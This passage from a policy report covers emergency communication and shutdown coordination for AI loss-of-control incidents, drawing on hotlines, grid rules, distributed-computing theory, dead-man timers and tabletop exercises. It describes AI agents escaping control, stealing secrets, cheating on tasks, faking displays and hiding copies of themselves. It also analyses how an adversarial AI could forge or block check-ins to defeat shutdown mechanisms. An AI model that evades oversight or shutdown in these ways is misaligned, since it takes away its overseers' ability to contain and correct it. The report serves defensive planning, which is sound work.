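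*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers from a Washington think tank, focuses on the American federal government. It recommends making the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, the lead agency for AI risks. It also recommends that AI companies help update CISA's incident playbooks, that the industry be represented in a planned centre for sharing information about AI threats, and that a standing process be set up to review each incident afterwards. These measures would not give a lab a secure line, but the person who answered its call would probably have met the caller. CISA's staff losses make the plan harder to carry out than it was when the report was written.

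Specialists seem to agree that this work is worth doing. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and research to rank possible projects. The leaders ranked sharing threat information and incident reports second in importance, and response playbooks third in value for money. The group was small, and some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

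A lab may know whom to call without knowing what the other side will do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that labs' safety policies concentrate on prevention, so the essential conversations would happen for the first time during a crisis. Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file their plans for a set of scenarios, stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans to find gaps. For example, a lab's plan might rely on its provider to cut a link in ten minutes, while the provider's plan requires a court order.

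Mengesha acknowledges that companies have reasons to resist, since vague plans preserve a firm's bargaining power, and the firm pays for preparation while everyone shares the benefit. The proposal therefore includes rewards for good plans, such as easier access to public contracts, and possibly a bond that a company loses if it fails to act when its own trigger occurs. The registry would also create a danger by holding every organisation's response plan in one place. Mengesha would restrict access to the filings, but for this kind of emergency the authority should also keep them off networked computers and give each organisation a paper copy of only the parts it needs.

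Research on human disasters offers another argument for a single shared standard procedure. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) recalls studying the messages Israelis exchanged during a search for three kidnapped teenagers, when a military order kept official news from the public. People trusted one rumour without checking its content because it was worded like a statement from an army spokesperson. Officials corrected no rumours during the operation. Simon also helped develop a procedure, based on expert consensus, for two countries to coordinate their use of social media in a shared disaster.

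This work suggests that duty officers in an AI emergency need a way to verify messages besides judging whether they sound official. A common procedure would give them the same form, key check and meaning for each order, whichever company is calling. The inference is uncertain because Simon studied the public, and trained duty officers may be harder to fool. But a provider that serves six labs would surely make fewer mistakes with one form than with six.

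### The power grid's rules for talking

North American power companies already follow binding rules of this kind. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, requires the main control centres to have an everyday channel for talking to specified neighbours and a backup that doesn't use the same infrastructure. They must test the backup every month. If the test fails, they have two hours to start repairs or name a substitute. If the everyday channel fails for half an hour or more, they have an hour from detecting the failure to tell the organisations they normally reach through it.

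A second NERC standard covers spoken instructions between operators, such as an order to open a circuit breaker. The receiver repeats the instruction, and the sender confirms that the repetition is right. If no reply comes, or the receiver hasn't understood, the sender must take some other action instead of assuming the job is done.

The blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, strongly influenced the spoken rules. Alarm software had failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and its operators didn't realise. Neighbouring organisations telephoned about lines that were tripping, but the operators saw normal screens and took more than an hour to understand how serious the situation was. An AI system that controlled a utility's displays could deliberately make them look normal during an emergency. Operators should therefore treat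 a call that contradicts their screens as evidence that the screens may be wrong.

Most of these rules would suit labs and cloud providers with little change, particularly the monthly test and the two-hour limit. But they are weak against an adversary who listens in or impersonates someone. Intruders can get into two telephone systems even if the systems are physically separate. Another NERC standard requires companies to protect live data passing between control centres, but it exempts speech. Control room staff have traditionally relied on dedicated lines and familiar voices, and a familiar voice can be cloned.

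An operator has no duty to follow instructions from an AI lab, and has good reason not to. Grid operators take instructions from their regional coordinator. A lab that wants a power company to isolate a data centre would need to persuade that coordinator or a government agency, so it should find out in advance which one.

### Tips from AI agents

Some warnings may come from AI systems. Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) announced two hotlines, opened in September 2026, for agents to report other agents' misbehaviour. According to Сизов (2026), in *Агенти ШІ тепер можуть робити доноси один на одного*, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three outside investigators of the July attack, built one for agents that can do little more than read web pages. The other is for agents with full internet access. It lets them make a report public and also accepts reports from humans.

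Agents might use such a service. Сизов describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical problems and cheating spread after one found a loophole. About a quarter of the agents turned against the cheaters by checking the false proofs, warning the others and complaining to the organisers, sometimes through a tool meant for reporting software faults. In the July attack, however, Simon notes that only a handful of the agents considered alerting a person, and none did.

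Assessing a report is harder than delivering it. Recipients can't tell from an anonymous message whether it came from an honest agent, a prankster or the system under suspicion. A misbehaving model could accuse the AI assistant that responders are using to read logs, or hide a true report among ten thousand false ones. Several matching reports may not confirm a claim, because one system can send them all.

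The agents in July had this problem too. Simon writes that anyone could post on their message board under any name, and that some agents responded by publishing signing keys, about nineteen by the investigators' count. Signatures let an agent check that two messages came from the same source, but they did not correct the agents' mistaken belief about the scoring program, which agents kept confirming to one another without new evidence.

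A lab could have the platform that runs its agents sign each report, so that investigators know which run it came from. An outside hotline can't do that without the labs' help. For now, tips are best used to decide where to look. If a tip names a server and a time, somebody can check the server's logs in minutes. A tip alone should never be enough to stop a system that other people depend on, or to clear a system of suspicion.

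### The Washington and Moscow hotline

Governments have the same difficulties as companies, and the consequences of a mistake are worse. Their best-known solution is the direct link between the United States and the Soviet Union, which the two governments agreed on in June 1963 and opened on August 30. During the Cuban missile crisis the previous October, formal messages between President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took many hours to send, decode and translate. To save time, Khrushchev had important replies read out on Moscow radio.

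The link has always carried text, although films usually show a red telephone. It began with teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent over a wire. The main circuit ran by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The machines encrypted each message with a tape of random characters that they used only once. Each government supplied the tapes for its own messages and delivered them through its embassy in the other's capital. The method works on the same principle as the lab's printed key sheets, and it meant that neither government had to reveal its secret codes to the other.

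The planners of the Washington-Moscow hotline preferred text because a leader speaking in a crisis might answer too quickly, and an interpreter might get a word or a tone wrong. With text, each leader writes in their own language, the other side's translators work from the exact words, advisers have time to read them, and both sides keep a record. Voice cloning is now another reason to prefer text. The two governments added satellite links in the 1970s, fax in the 1980s and email in 2008. Operators send test messages every hour, so each side soon knows if the link has failed.

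President Johnson used the hotline between Washington and Moscow on June 8, 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and US aircraft were taking off from a carrier to help. Johnson told Moscow what had happened and why the planes were in the air, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought they were attacking Egypt.

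In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to share warnings about cyber incidents through their nuclear risk reduction centres, which already exchanged arms control notices around the clock. The two governments could warn each other about AI incidents the same way. Their warnings would reach trained staff over a tested link, which none of the reporting laws provides.

### The United States and China

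Washington and Beijing have much less in place, although most of the leading labs are in their two countries. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of a brief written commitment, issued in September 2026 after President Xi's state visit. The governments set up a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "SI incidents", after President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese text uses "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident, says when the channel would open or names the office that would answer.

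Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials met in New York before the summit and discussed sharing information on risks and giving early warning of threats. Early warning would be the most valuable part, but it isn't in the published text. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary from late September, describes the channel as still a concept. It names US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the American lead and finds no clear counterpart on the Chinese side. It lists unsettled questions, including who decides that something is a serious threat to national security and whether one side alone can set the threshold for notification.

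Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said, without giving details, that the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and that a Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. A ministry planning for an emergency should rely only on the September text, which promises a channel but does not describe it.

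Even after a channel is set up, it works only if the other side is willing to answer. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary, according to the Pentagon. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. That work may matter as much as the AI channel, because the armed forces will also be watching during an unexplained attack.

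### China's domestic planning

China has gone further than many countries in treating AI as a possible source of national emergencies. Zhang and colleagues point to the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as risks to monitor and prevent. Two months later, Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI.

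TC260, a Chinese national standards committee, issued detailed guidelines for providers of generative AI in September 2025. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. Under them, providers should prepare plans, monitor a model's inputs and outputs automatically, act quickly and review their performance afterwards. A separate, non-binding TC260 framework lists preventing loss of control among its principles.

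Zhang and colleagues judge that Chinese rules still deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems. They recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks and to commit in advance to safety measures. They write much more about preventing emergencies than about communicating during one, and they don't explain how a Chinese lab would authenticate an urgent call to the authorities. The four severity levels could still be useful abroad. If the two governments can't agree on what counts as a serious threat, they might find it easier to agree on a scale, as nuclear regulators did for accidents, and then on the level at which each must call the other.

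### CATALINK

The Moscow link connects two governments, but an AI incident could involve many. The Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, has proposed CATALINK, a network that would supplement existing hotlines and that leaders of several nuclear-armed states could use at once. It is designed to work after a war or cyberattack has damaged normal communications.

The proposal has two main parts. One is a small, simple device that would let a leader's staff write and read short messages, and would encrypt and authenticate them. The other is a network that could carry those messages over several kinds of link, including radio, so that some route remains if cables or satellites fail. The designers want the hardware and software to be open to inspection, because no government will trust a crisis device that a rival built in secret.

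CATALINK's simplicity is its best feature for an AI emergency. A device that only handles short texts has far fewer hidden flaws than a phone, and experts from each country could examine all of its code. Publishing the design also lets a hostile AI system study it, but secrecy would offer little protection because such a system might steal the plans. The devices would have to stay off ordinary networks, and each government would need to guard its own against tampering. CATALINK is still a proposal, and the hardest part may be persuading governments to maintain a device they hope never to use.

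### How an incident could become a conflict

A false report from an AI system may already have come close to causing a clash. According to a CNN story retold by Huxiu, a US intelligence analyst used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot's report wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. An error like this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. The Pentagon declined to comment and a Chinese spokesperson claimed to know nothing about the matter, so the details rest on CNN's four sources.

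Suppose AI agents escape from a test at an American lab and break into a Chinese power company. Chinese investigators trace them to servers in the United States. They can't tell whether the break-in was an accident or an attack by the US government, and the US government would call it an accident either way. The agents or a third party could also send Washington a fake Chinese threat, or block the American explanation from reaching Beijing.

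An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the content of the first call. Suppose Chinese officials start out 70 percent sure that the attack is deliberate. They expect an American call to explain the incident 80 percent of the time if it was an accident, and 40 percent of the time, as a lie, if it was an attack. After such a call, the chance of a deliberate attack is:

(0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 54 percent

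A verified call that only denies responsibility therefore changes little. But if the caller also hands over the addresses of the agents' servers, the credentials they stole and a way to confirm that the lab has stopped the agents, and an attacker would disclose all this only 5 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 13 percent. If no call comes, it rises to 88 percent, so an adversary could make war more likely by blocking an honest message. Hourly tests like those on the Moscow link would limit this risk, because officials would know that the line was down and could stop treating the silence as a signal.

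Before making such a call, the two governments would need to exchange most of what it requires, either in person or through their embassies.

| What to exchange | Why |
|---|---|
| Names of the duty desks, with deputies and working languages | Someone with the right authority answers at any hour |
| Contact details on at least two separate routes | Blocking one route doesn't silence the other |
| Sheets of one-time keys | Each side can check that a message is genuine and unchanged |
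| A message form with an agreed severity scale | Translators and duty officers know what each field means |
| A timetable for test messages | Both sides can recognise a broken link |
| A list of the technical facts each side would share | Officials can clear sensitive details before they need them |

The United Nations already has a directory, opened in 2024, where governments list diplomatic and technical contacts for serious cyber incidents. The UN sends these contacts test messages to check that somebody replies. It could easily add contacts for AI incidents. However, a directory on a website can't hold secret keys, and an adversary might alter its entries, so governments would still need printed copies.

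The lab would have to supply the facts for the first call, because the government wouldn't know which servers the agents had used. A diplomat who learns of the incident from a regulator's form three days later can offer the other side only a denial. Before any emergency, the lab and its government should therefore agree on which technical details the government may pass to a rival state, and who can approve their release at any hour.

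## What should happen when no channel can be trusted?

Printed numbers, key sheets and hotlines help only if at least one message gets through and the receiver can believe it. An adversary might block every route the lead tries, or send so many convincing fakes that nobody can tell which messages are real. Computer scientists proved decades ago that some kinds of coordination are impossible under these conditions. How well people can still coordinate depends mostly on what they agreed beforehand.

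### Two generals who must attack together

Suppose copies of the suspect model are running at two cloud providers. Cutting both off at 3 a.m. would contain the model, but cutting off only one would warn the copy at the other. The providers can reach each other only over links that sometimes lose messages.

This is the two generals problem. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes two divisions of an army on separate hilltops, with the enemy in the valley between. The divisions will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture, and neither will attack unless sure that the other will too.

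General A sends a messenger to General B to propose an attack at dawn. A can't tell whether the messenger arrived, so A waits for an acknowledgement. B sends one but can't tell whether it arrived, and knows that A won't attack without it. B therefore waits for A to acknowledge the acknowledgement. Each further message confirms the previous one but needs to be confirmed itself, even if the messenger gets through every time.

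No cleverer exchange of messages would help. Suppose a procedure let the generals attack together once ten messages had arrived. Whoever sent the tenth would have to attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the procedure ensures that the generals always act together, the other one would have to attack even if it hadn't, so nine messages are enough. The same argument removes the ninth, then the eighth, until the generals attack together without any message arriving, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the plan.

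The two providers therefore can't be certain of acting together, however many confirmations they exchange, but they can be fairly confident. One provider could decide to cut its link at 3:00 whatever happens, and send that time to the other over four separate routes. If each route loses one message in five, all four fail 0.16 percent of the time (0.2⁴). This assumes that messages get lost independently and by chance, but an adversary that can block one route may be able to block the others.

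A provider also risks less by acting alone than a general does. Let *q* be the chance that the other provider also cuts its link, *G* the harm that a joint cut would prevent, and *W* the extra harm from a lone cut that alerts the other copy. Cutting is better than waiting when *q* × *G* exceeds (1 − *q*) × *W*. If *G* is $50 million and *W* is $10 million, a provider should cut its link whenever *q* is above about 17 percent.

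Perfect simultaneity is even harder, and Halpern and Moses show that it can be impossible even when every message arrives, if the delay is uncertain. But a shutdown doesn't need perfect simultaneity. Two ordinary quartz clocks set together usually drift apart by less than a minute in a month, and agents could take about five actions in a minute at the average pace Hugging Face recorded in July.

### Traitors among the generals

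Messages that arrive may also be lies. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a commander can send an order to other generals when some of the group, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All the loyal generals must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

Three parties can't guarantee coordination if one is a traitor and the messages are unsigned. Suppose a lab gives orders to two providers. The lab tells the first provider to cut, but the second provider reports that the lab told it to keep running. An adversary may control the second provider and be lying about the order, or it may control the lab and have sent each provider a different order. The first provider can't tell these cases apart because it receives the same messages in both. It must obey the order in case the lab is honest,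 so it cuts. By the same reasoning, a second provider that was told to keep running must keep running. If the lab is the traitor, the two honest providers therefore do opposite things.

To cope with *f* traitors, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members, so it needs four for one traitor and seven for two. This follows from the fact that three parties cannot cope with one traitor among them. If a smaller group could cope with *f* traitors, three parties could divide its members' roles among themselves, with at most *f* roles each, and use the same method to cope with one traitor.

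Four parties, a lab and three providers, can coordinate even if one of them lies. Each provider tells the other two what it heard from the lab, then follows the majority of the three reports. If a provider lies, each honest provider still has two true reports and one false one. If the lab lies, all three providers end up with the same three reports, so they reach the same decision. If there is no majority, they follow an order agreed in advance.

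Signatures make the problem much easier, because a traitor can no longer misreport what the lab ordered. If the lab signs "cut" for one provider and "keep running" for the other, the providers can compare the orders and see that the lab is the traitor. With signatures that nobody can forge and anyone can check, agreement is possible with any number of traitors. Printed one-time keys don't meet that standard, because only a provider with the matching sheet can check the tag on a stop order, and that provider could have made the tag itself. A group that relies on key sheets therefore still needs 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors, while a group with hardware signing keys does not.

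Even the signed version assumes that messages between loyal generals arrive, and that each general can tell when a message is missing. Lamport and colleagues explain that detecting a missing message in practice requires deadlines and synchronised clocks. Signatures are therefore little help against an adversary that blocks every message. Even if every provider faithfully follows the lead's order, the order may be a bad one because the model has deceived the lead.

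For a single cluster, the lab can avoid much of this difficulty by letting each provider cut its own link on one valid order, without consulting the others. Restarting can wait, so all the providers should agree before any of them restarts.

### Agreeing on what silence means

The two generals are stuck partly because they start without a plan to attack, as *A computer scientist looks at game theory* points out. If they had met the day before and agreed to attack at dawn unless they heard otherwise, they would need no messenger. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may get lost, a group can't gain common knowledge of anything it wouldn't have known without messages. Common knowledge means that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A plan made in person and the time on a wall clock can both be common knowledge because neither depends on messages.

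The lab and its two providers could agree on a default action, in which each provider cuts the cluster's links if no valid message arrives by a set time. An adversary then couldn't prevent the shutdown by blocking every channel, because doing so would trigger it.

The uncertainty still affects the decision to carry on. If the lab's message reaches one provider but not the other, one cluster stops and the other keeps running. The default should therefore be the action that does less harm if only some people take it, or if they take it by mistake. That is nearly always disconnection for a research cluster, but it may not be for a hospital's computers.

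A regular check-in signal prevents the default. For example, every four hours someone on the lab's security team calls the provider on a clean phone and reads the next code from a printed sheet. The duty officer checks the code and resets a timer. If the deadline passes, the officer spends 15 minutes calling the printed phone numbers, and then the timer opens a switch that disconnects the cluster's network cable. Four hours is a compromise, but a daily check-in would have been much too slow at Hugging Face, where agents had a token for the staff chat within hours.

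A person has to send the signal, because a server programmed to send it would keep doing so after a takeover. Trains have long had a similar safeguard, a pedal that stops the train if the driver releases it. Near Waterfall in Australia in January 2003, a driver had a heart attack at the controls, and an inquiry found that the weight of the driver's legs had probably held the pedal in place. The train derailed and seven people died. Codes read out by a half-asleep security officer would likewise give little assurance that all is well. Before each call, the officer should check something the model can't alter, such as the traffic figures from the provider's own equipment.

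The switch must also disconnect the link if it fails. Gruetzemacher argues that the same should happen if an adversary compromises the shutdown mechanism itself. One option is a switch that stays closed only while the timer powers it, so cutting the timer's power also cuts the link. The timer needs its own clock, because an adversary that controls network time could otherwise postpone the deadline indefinitely. Gruetzemacher would extend the idea to autonomous robots, which would need regular cryptographic permission from human-controlled equipment to keep working. Hardware that software can't override would enforce this requirement.

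The contract should let the duty officer disconnect the cluster at once, instead of waiting four hours, if the officer can already see it sending data to strangers.

### Circuit breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into accidents and adversarial cases. In an accident, AI systems interact too fast or depend on one another too closely for people to keep up, and the problem ends once the systems are separated. The remedy is an automatic circuit breaker that is easy to reset, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash or the systems that shut down a nuclear reactor. An adversary adapts to whatever the responders do, so Gruetzemacher proposes deliberate steps of increasing severity, each kept in place until people have verified that the threat is gone.

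The table gives Gruetzemacher's three levels of severity. The last column adds a suggestion for how much each level should depend on silence.

| Severity | Breaker for an accident | Escalation against an adversary | What silence alone should trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no serious disruption to infrastructure | Automatic kill switches and limits within one facility | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems | Disconnection of the cluster |
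| 1: serious restrictions on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns of AI systems; dividing up national networks | Cutting networks and computing, with other countries' help | A call to officials, who decide |
| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Coordinated shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production | Nothing |

Responders will rarely know in the first hour whether they face an accident or an adversary, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework gives no way to tell. At the lowest level they needn't decide immediately, since they should isolate the system in either case. The difference matters when someone wants to reconnect it. Gruetzemacher describes an adversary that hides pieces of itself on consumer devices. A small program monitors the news for signs that restrictions are easing, then reassembles the system. A breaker that resets itself after an hour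 would suit an accident, but it could help such an adversary return. The lab should therefore let the breaker trip automatically but require people to reset it.

Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable at the highest level, because a false alarm could be catastrophic. But the framework leaves open whether a widespread shutdown might become the default if nobody can reach the people in charge of the infrastructure. That exception looks unwise, because an ordinary communications failure can also make those people unreachable, and a needless power cut across a continent could kill a great many people.

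### How often would silence be a false alarm?

Suppose the check-in travels over one telephone link, which fails by accident twice a year, and a real takeover has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. If the provider stops the cluster whenever a check-in doesn't arrive, it will make an average of 200 false stops for each real one (2 ÷ 0.01). At $300,000 per false stop, the scheme costs $600,000 a year. If it prevents $30 million of harm in a real takeover, its average benefit is only $300,000 a year.

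If outage lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of four hours, about 5 percent of outages last more than 12 hours. Waiting that long before stopping the cluster would reduce false stops to one every ten years, or ten for each real takeover, but it would also give the model an extra 12 hours to act if the takeover were real.

Adding links works much better on paper. Suppose the lab sends its check-in over three independent links, and the provider stops the cluster only if all three are silent at once. Each link fails twice a year for four hours, so it is down for 8 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or about 0.09 percent of the time. A triple silence begins when one link fails while the other two are already down:

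3 × 2 × (8 ÷ 8,760)² ≈ 0.000005

That is about five false stops in a million years. This estimate is too low to be credible, because it assumes that the links have no shared causes of failure. If one outage in a hundred has a cause that takes down all three links together, the rate rises to 2 × 0.01, or 0.02 a year. The provider would then make a false stop about once every 50 years, which is about 4,000 times as often as the formula suggests and twice as often as real takeovers occur. That rate would still be well worth accepting if each stop cost $300,000, but far too high if each stop blacked out a city.

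On November 24, 1961, the American air force learned that seemingly separate channels can fail from a shared cause. Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, lost contact with the missile warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Officers tried to call the air defence headquarters in Colorado, but that line was dead too. A Soviet attack could have explained both failures, and bomber crews prepared to take off. A B-52 flying near Thule then reported that the base was intact. The lines had all run through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

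The bomber helped because its crew could see whether the radar was still there without depending on the telephone network. Similarly, a cloud provider could send someone to the lab before taking any step it couldn't easily reverse.

### Faked and blocked signals

These calculations assume that links fail at random, but an adversary can choose when they fail. If it can send valid check-ins, the provider can't distinguish a takeover from a normal day, so any rule that lets the cluster run on normal days will also let it run during the takeover. If the adversary can block every check-in, the result looks the same to the provider as the lab losing control and going quiet. A rule that stops the cluster in that case would therefore let the adversary stop it at any time.

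With three links, the provider can choose which of these dangers to guard against more strongly. The rates below assume independent failures.

| Stop the cluster when | Innocent stops a year | Signals to fake to keep it running | Links to block to force a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any link is silent | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Any two links are silent | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| All three links are silent | 0.000005 | 1 | 3 |

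The rule with the fewest false alarms is also the easiest to defeat by forgery. Stopping when two links go silent is probably the best choice for a lab that fears its own model, if each link has its own codes and a different person keeps each code sheet. If one sheet held the codes for all three links, an adversary that stole it could fake every signal. A code list on a server would be worse still, because it could easily have been among the 956 secrets that agents read at OpenAI on July 19.

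The adversary may find it easier to fool the people who send the codes. If its false logs convince all three that nothing is wrong, they will send genuine check-ins throughout the takeover, so a check-in should never outweigh other evidence of trouble.

Forced shutdowns are less dangerous for a research cluster, but an adversary could trigger them repeatedly to wear people down. After the fifth false stop in a month, a manager would be tempted to disable the timer. The lab should decide in advance who may suspend it and for how long, and require two people to approve any suspension. It should also keep the exact deadlines secret, since a model with access to them can plan around them.

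### Nuclear orders without a president

Governments faced a similar choice with nuclear weapons. If only the president could order their use, an enemy might prevent retaliation by killing the president or cutting the telephone lines. Declassified records show that in the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorized some senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, including an attack in which they could not reach him in time.

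In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, the new national security adviser, warned President Kennedy that a commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president. Kennedy later ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe. The locks made unauthorised use much harder, but they also meant that crews couldn't use the weapons unless someone sent them the code.

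Losing contact with commanders was especially dangerous at sea. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost touch with Moscow. According to some accounts, its exhausted captain thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Witnesses disagree about how close the crew came to firing.

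Later arrangements required more evidence than silence alone. Each British prime minister writes sealed letters to the commanders of the country's nuclear missile submarines, to be opened only if an attack has destroyed the government. The crew must first check for signs that Britain still functions, reportedly including BBC Radio 4 broadcasts. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, was more automated. By most accounts, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. It then checked for both nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of contact with the high command. It gave launch authority to a few officers in a bunker only if it detected both, and those officers still had to decide whether to launch.

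A lab can delegate far more freely than a nuclear power because its default action is much easier to undo. An officer who wrongly disconnects a cluster can reconnect it the next day. Shutting down a continent's electricity is closer to a missile launch, so governments that want that option should follow the later nuclear model, which requires consistent evidence of several kinds and leaves the final decision to a person.

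### If it controls everything, hasn't it already won?

Many people would object that these precautions are pointless. A system able to control every channel would presumably also have stolen the code sheets, fooled the duty officers and copied itself elsewhere before anyone missed a check-in. They would argue that a timer and a printed card can defeat only a system that posed little danger to the lab.

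In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their research for the American think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent system must obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a message that an AI called AIvan wants to intercept. As AIvan's abilities grow, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, Alice and Bob take their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals and adopt encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which works like the random tapes on the first Moscow hotline. AIvan cannot recover the text without the pad, however intelligent it is, because every message of that length is equally likely.

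AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* explains that strong cryptography needs mathematical problems with no efficient solution, and that no one knows whether the right kind exist. If they don't, two people may have no secure way to agree on a key over a public channel. Hardware signing keys could fail for related reasons, but printed one-time keys would not.

Cryptography can't guarantee that a message arrives, however, because an adversary can cut a cable or jam a radio without breaking any code. One-time keys prevent forgery and default actions deal with blocking, so a lab needs both. Neither helps much if the adversary can persuade the people involved. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, cites an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played an AI confined to a box and often talked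 the person guarding it into letting it out. Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that persuasion is never certain to work and might expose the attempt, especially if several people must approve. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and claim only that good safeguards can slow an adversary down and make it easier to detect.

The objection is right about the most extreme case, since a system that has secretly copied itself to thousands of computers and no longer needs the cluster will lose nothing when the timer runs out. But loss of control has degrees, which the objection ignores. A plan can help with the middle degree on Apollo Research's scale, harm that people can contain with difficulty, even if nothing would help with extinction. The July agents fell well short of total control, and both companies eventually shut them out.

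A plan can be worthwhile even if it usually fails. Suppose a serious takeover attempt has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, and nothing could stop nine out of ten such attempts. If the tenth would cause $10 billion of harm and a plan would halve that, the plan is worth an average of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $5 million, a year. A timer, a few phones and the staff to answer them would cost a lab much less.

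## How well have such plans held up in exercises?

The assumption that a plan would halve the harm from a takeover was a guess, and an exercise is the best way to check it short of a real emergency. Officials, companies and researchers have rehearsed AI emergencies since at least 2024, mostly in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through a scenario and decide what they would do. These exercises have revealed a good deal about what experts would want in a crisis. But no published AI exercise appears to have involved anyone reading, blocking or faking the participants' own messages, so there is almost no direct evidence on whether a plan for compromised channels would work.

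### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of one scenario, which RAND held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Everyone in the fourth run had worked in government, while 11 of the 12 people in the third were analysts, most of them junior.

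In the first half of the scenario, a cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Intelligence reports described similar attacks worldwide, but nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems around the world and had begun to take over factories. They communicated with nobody, and their motives were unknown.

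The response participants wanted depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted a response forceful enough to deter further moves, such as against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI system had done it, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so a wrong guess on the first day could rule out the right response later. This uncertainty is realistic, because Hugging Face took days to learn whose agents had attacked it in July 2026.

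Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested protecting critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They were less sure that the government could shut down selected systems, or that it knew which ones to unplug first.

Many participants said the country would need secure communications and backup systems for critical infrastructure. All four groups also proposed responses that relied on large-scale coordination with companies, other countries and civil society. But only one group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecoms, which would make ordinary calls and messages unreliable. The other groups had the same briefing about agents loose in global infrastructure, but seem to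 have planned as if they could still phone people. A lab shouldn't count on someone thinking of this problem during an emergency.

These results record expert judgement, not performance. Note-takers wrote down the discussion, and analysts later picked out the main issues and the capabilities and plans that participants wanted. Nobody had to reach a colleague, authenticate an order or get a machine switched off, so the exercises did not test whether they could. Participants also learned who the attacker was from a briefing they had no reason to doubt. Smith and colleagues plan further runs in which participants may have better tools for tracing an attack, or ready-made plans to criticise. Comparing those runs with the first four could show which preparations change people's decisions, but the groups are so small and varied that only a large difference would be strong evidence.

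### Loss of control at a fictional lab

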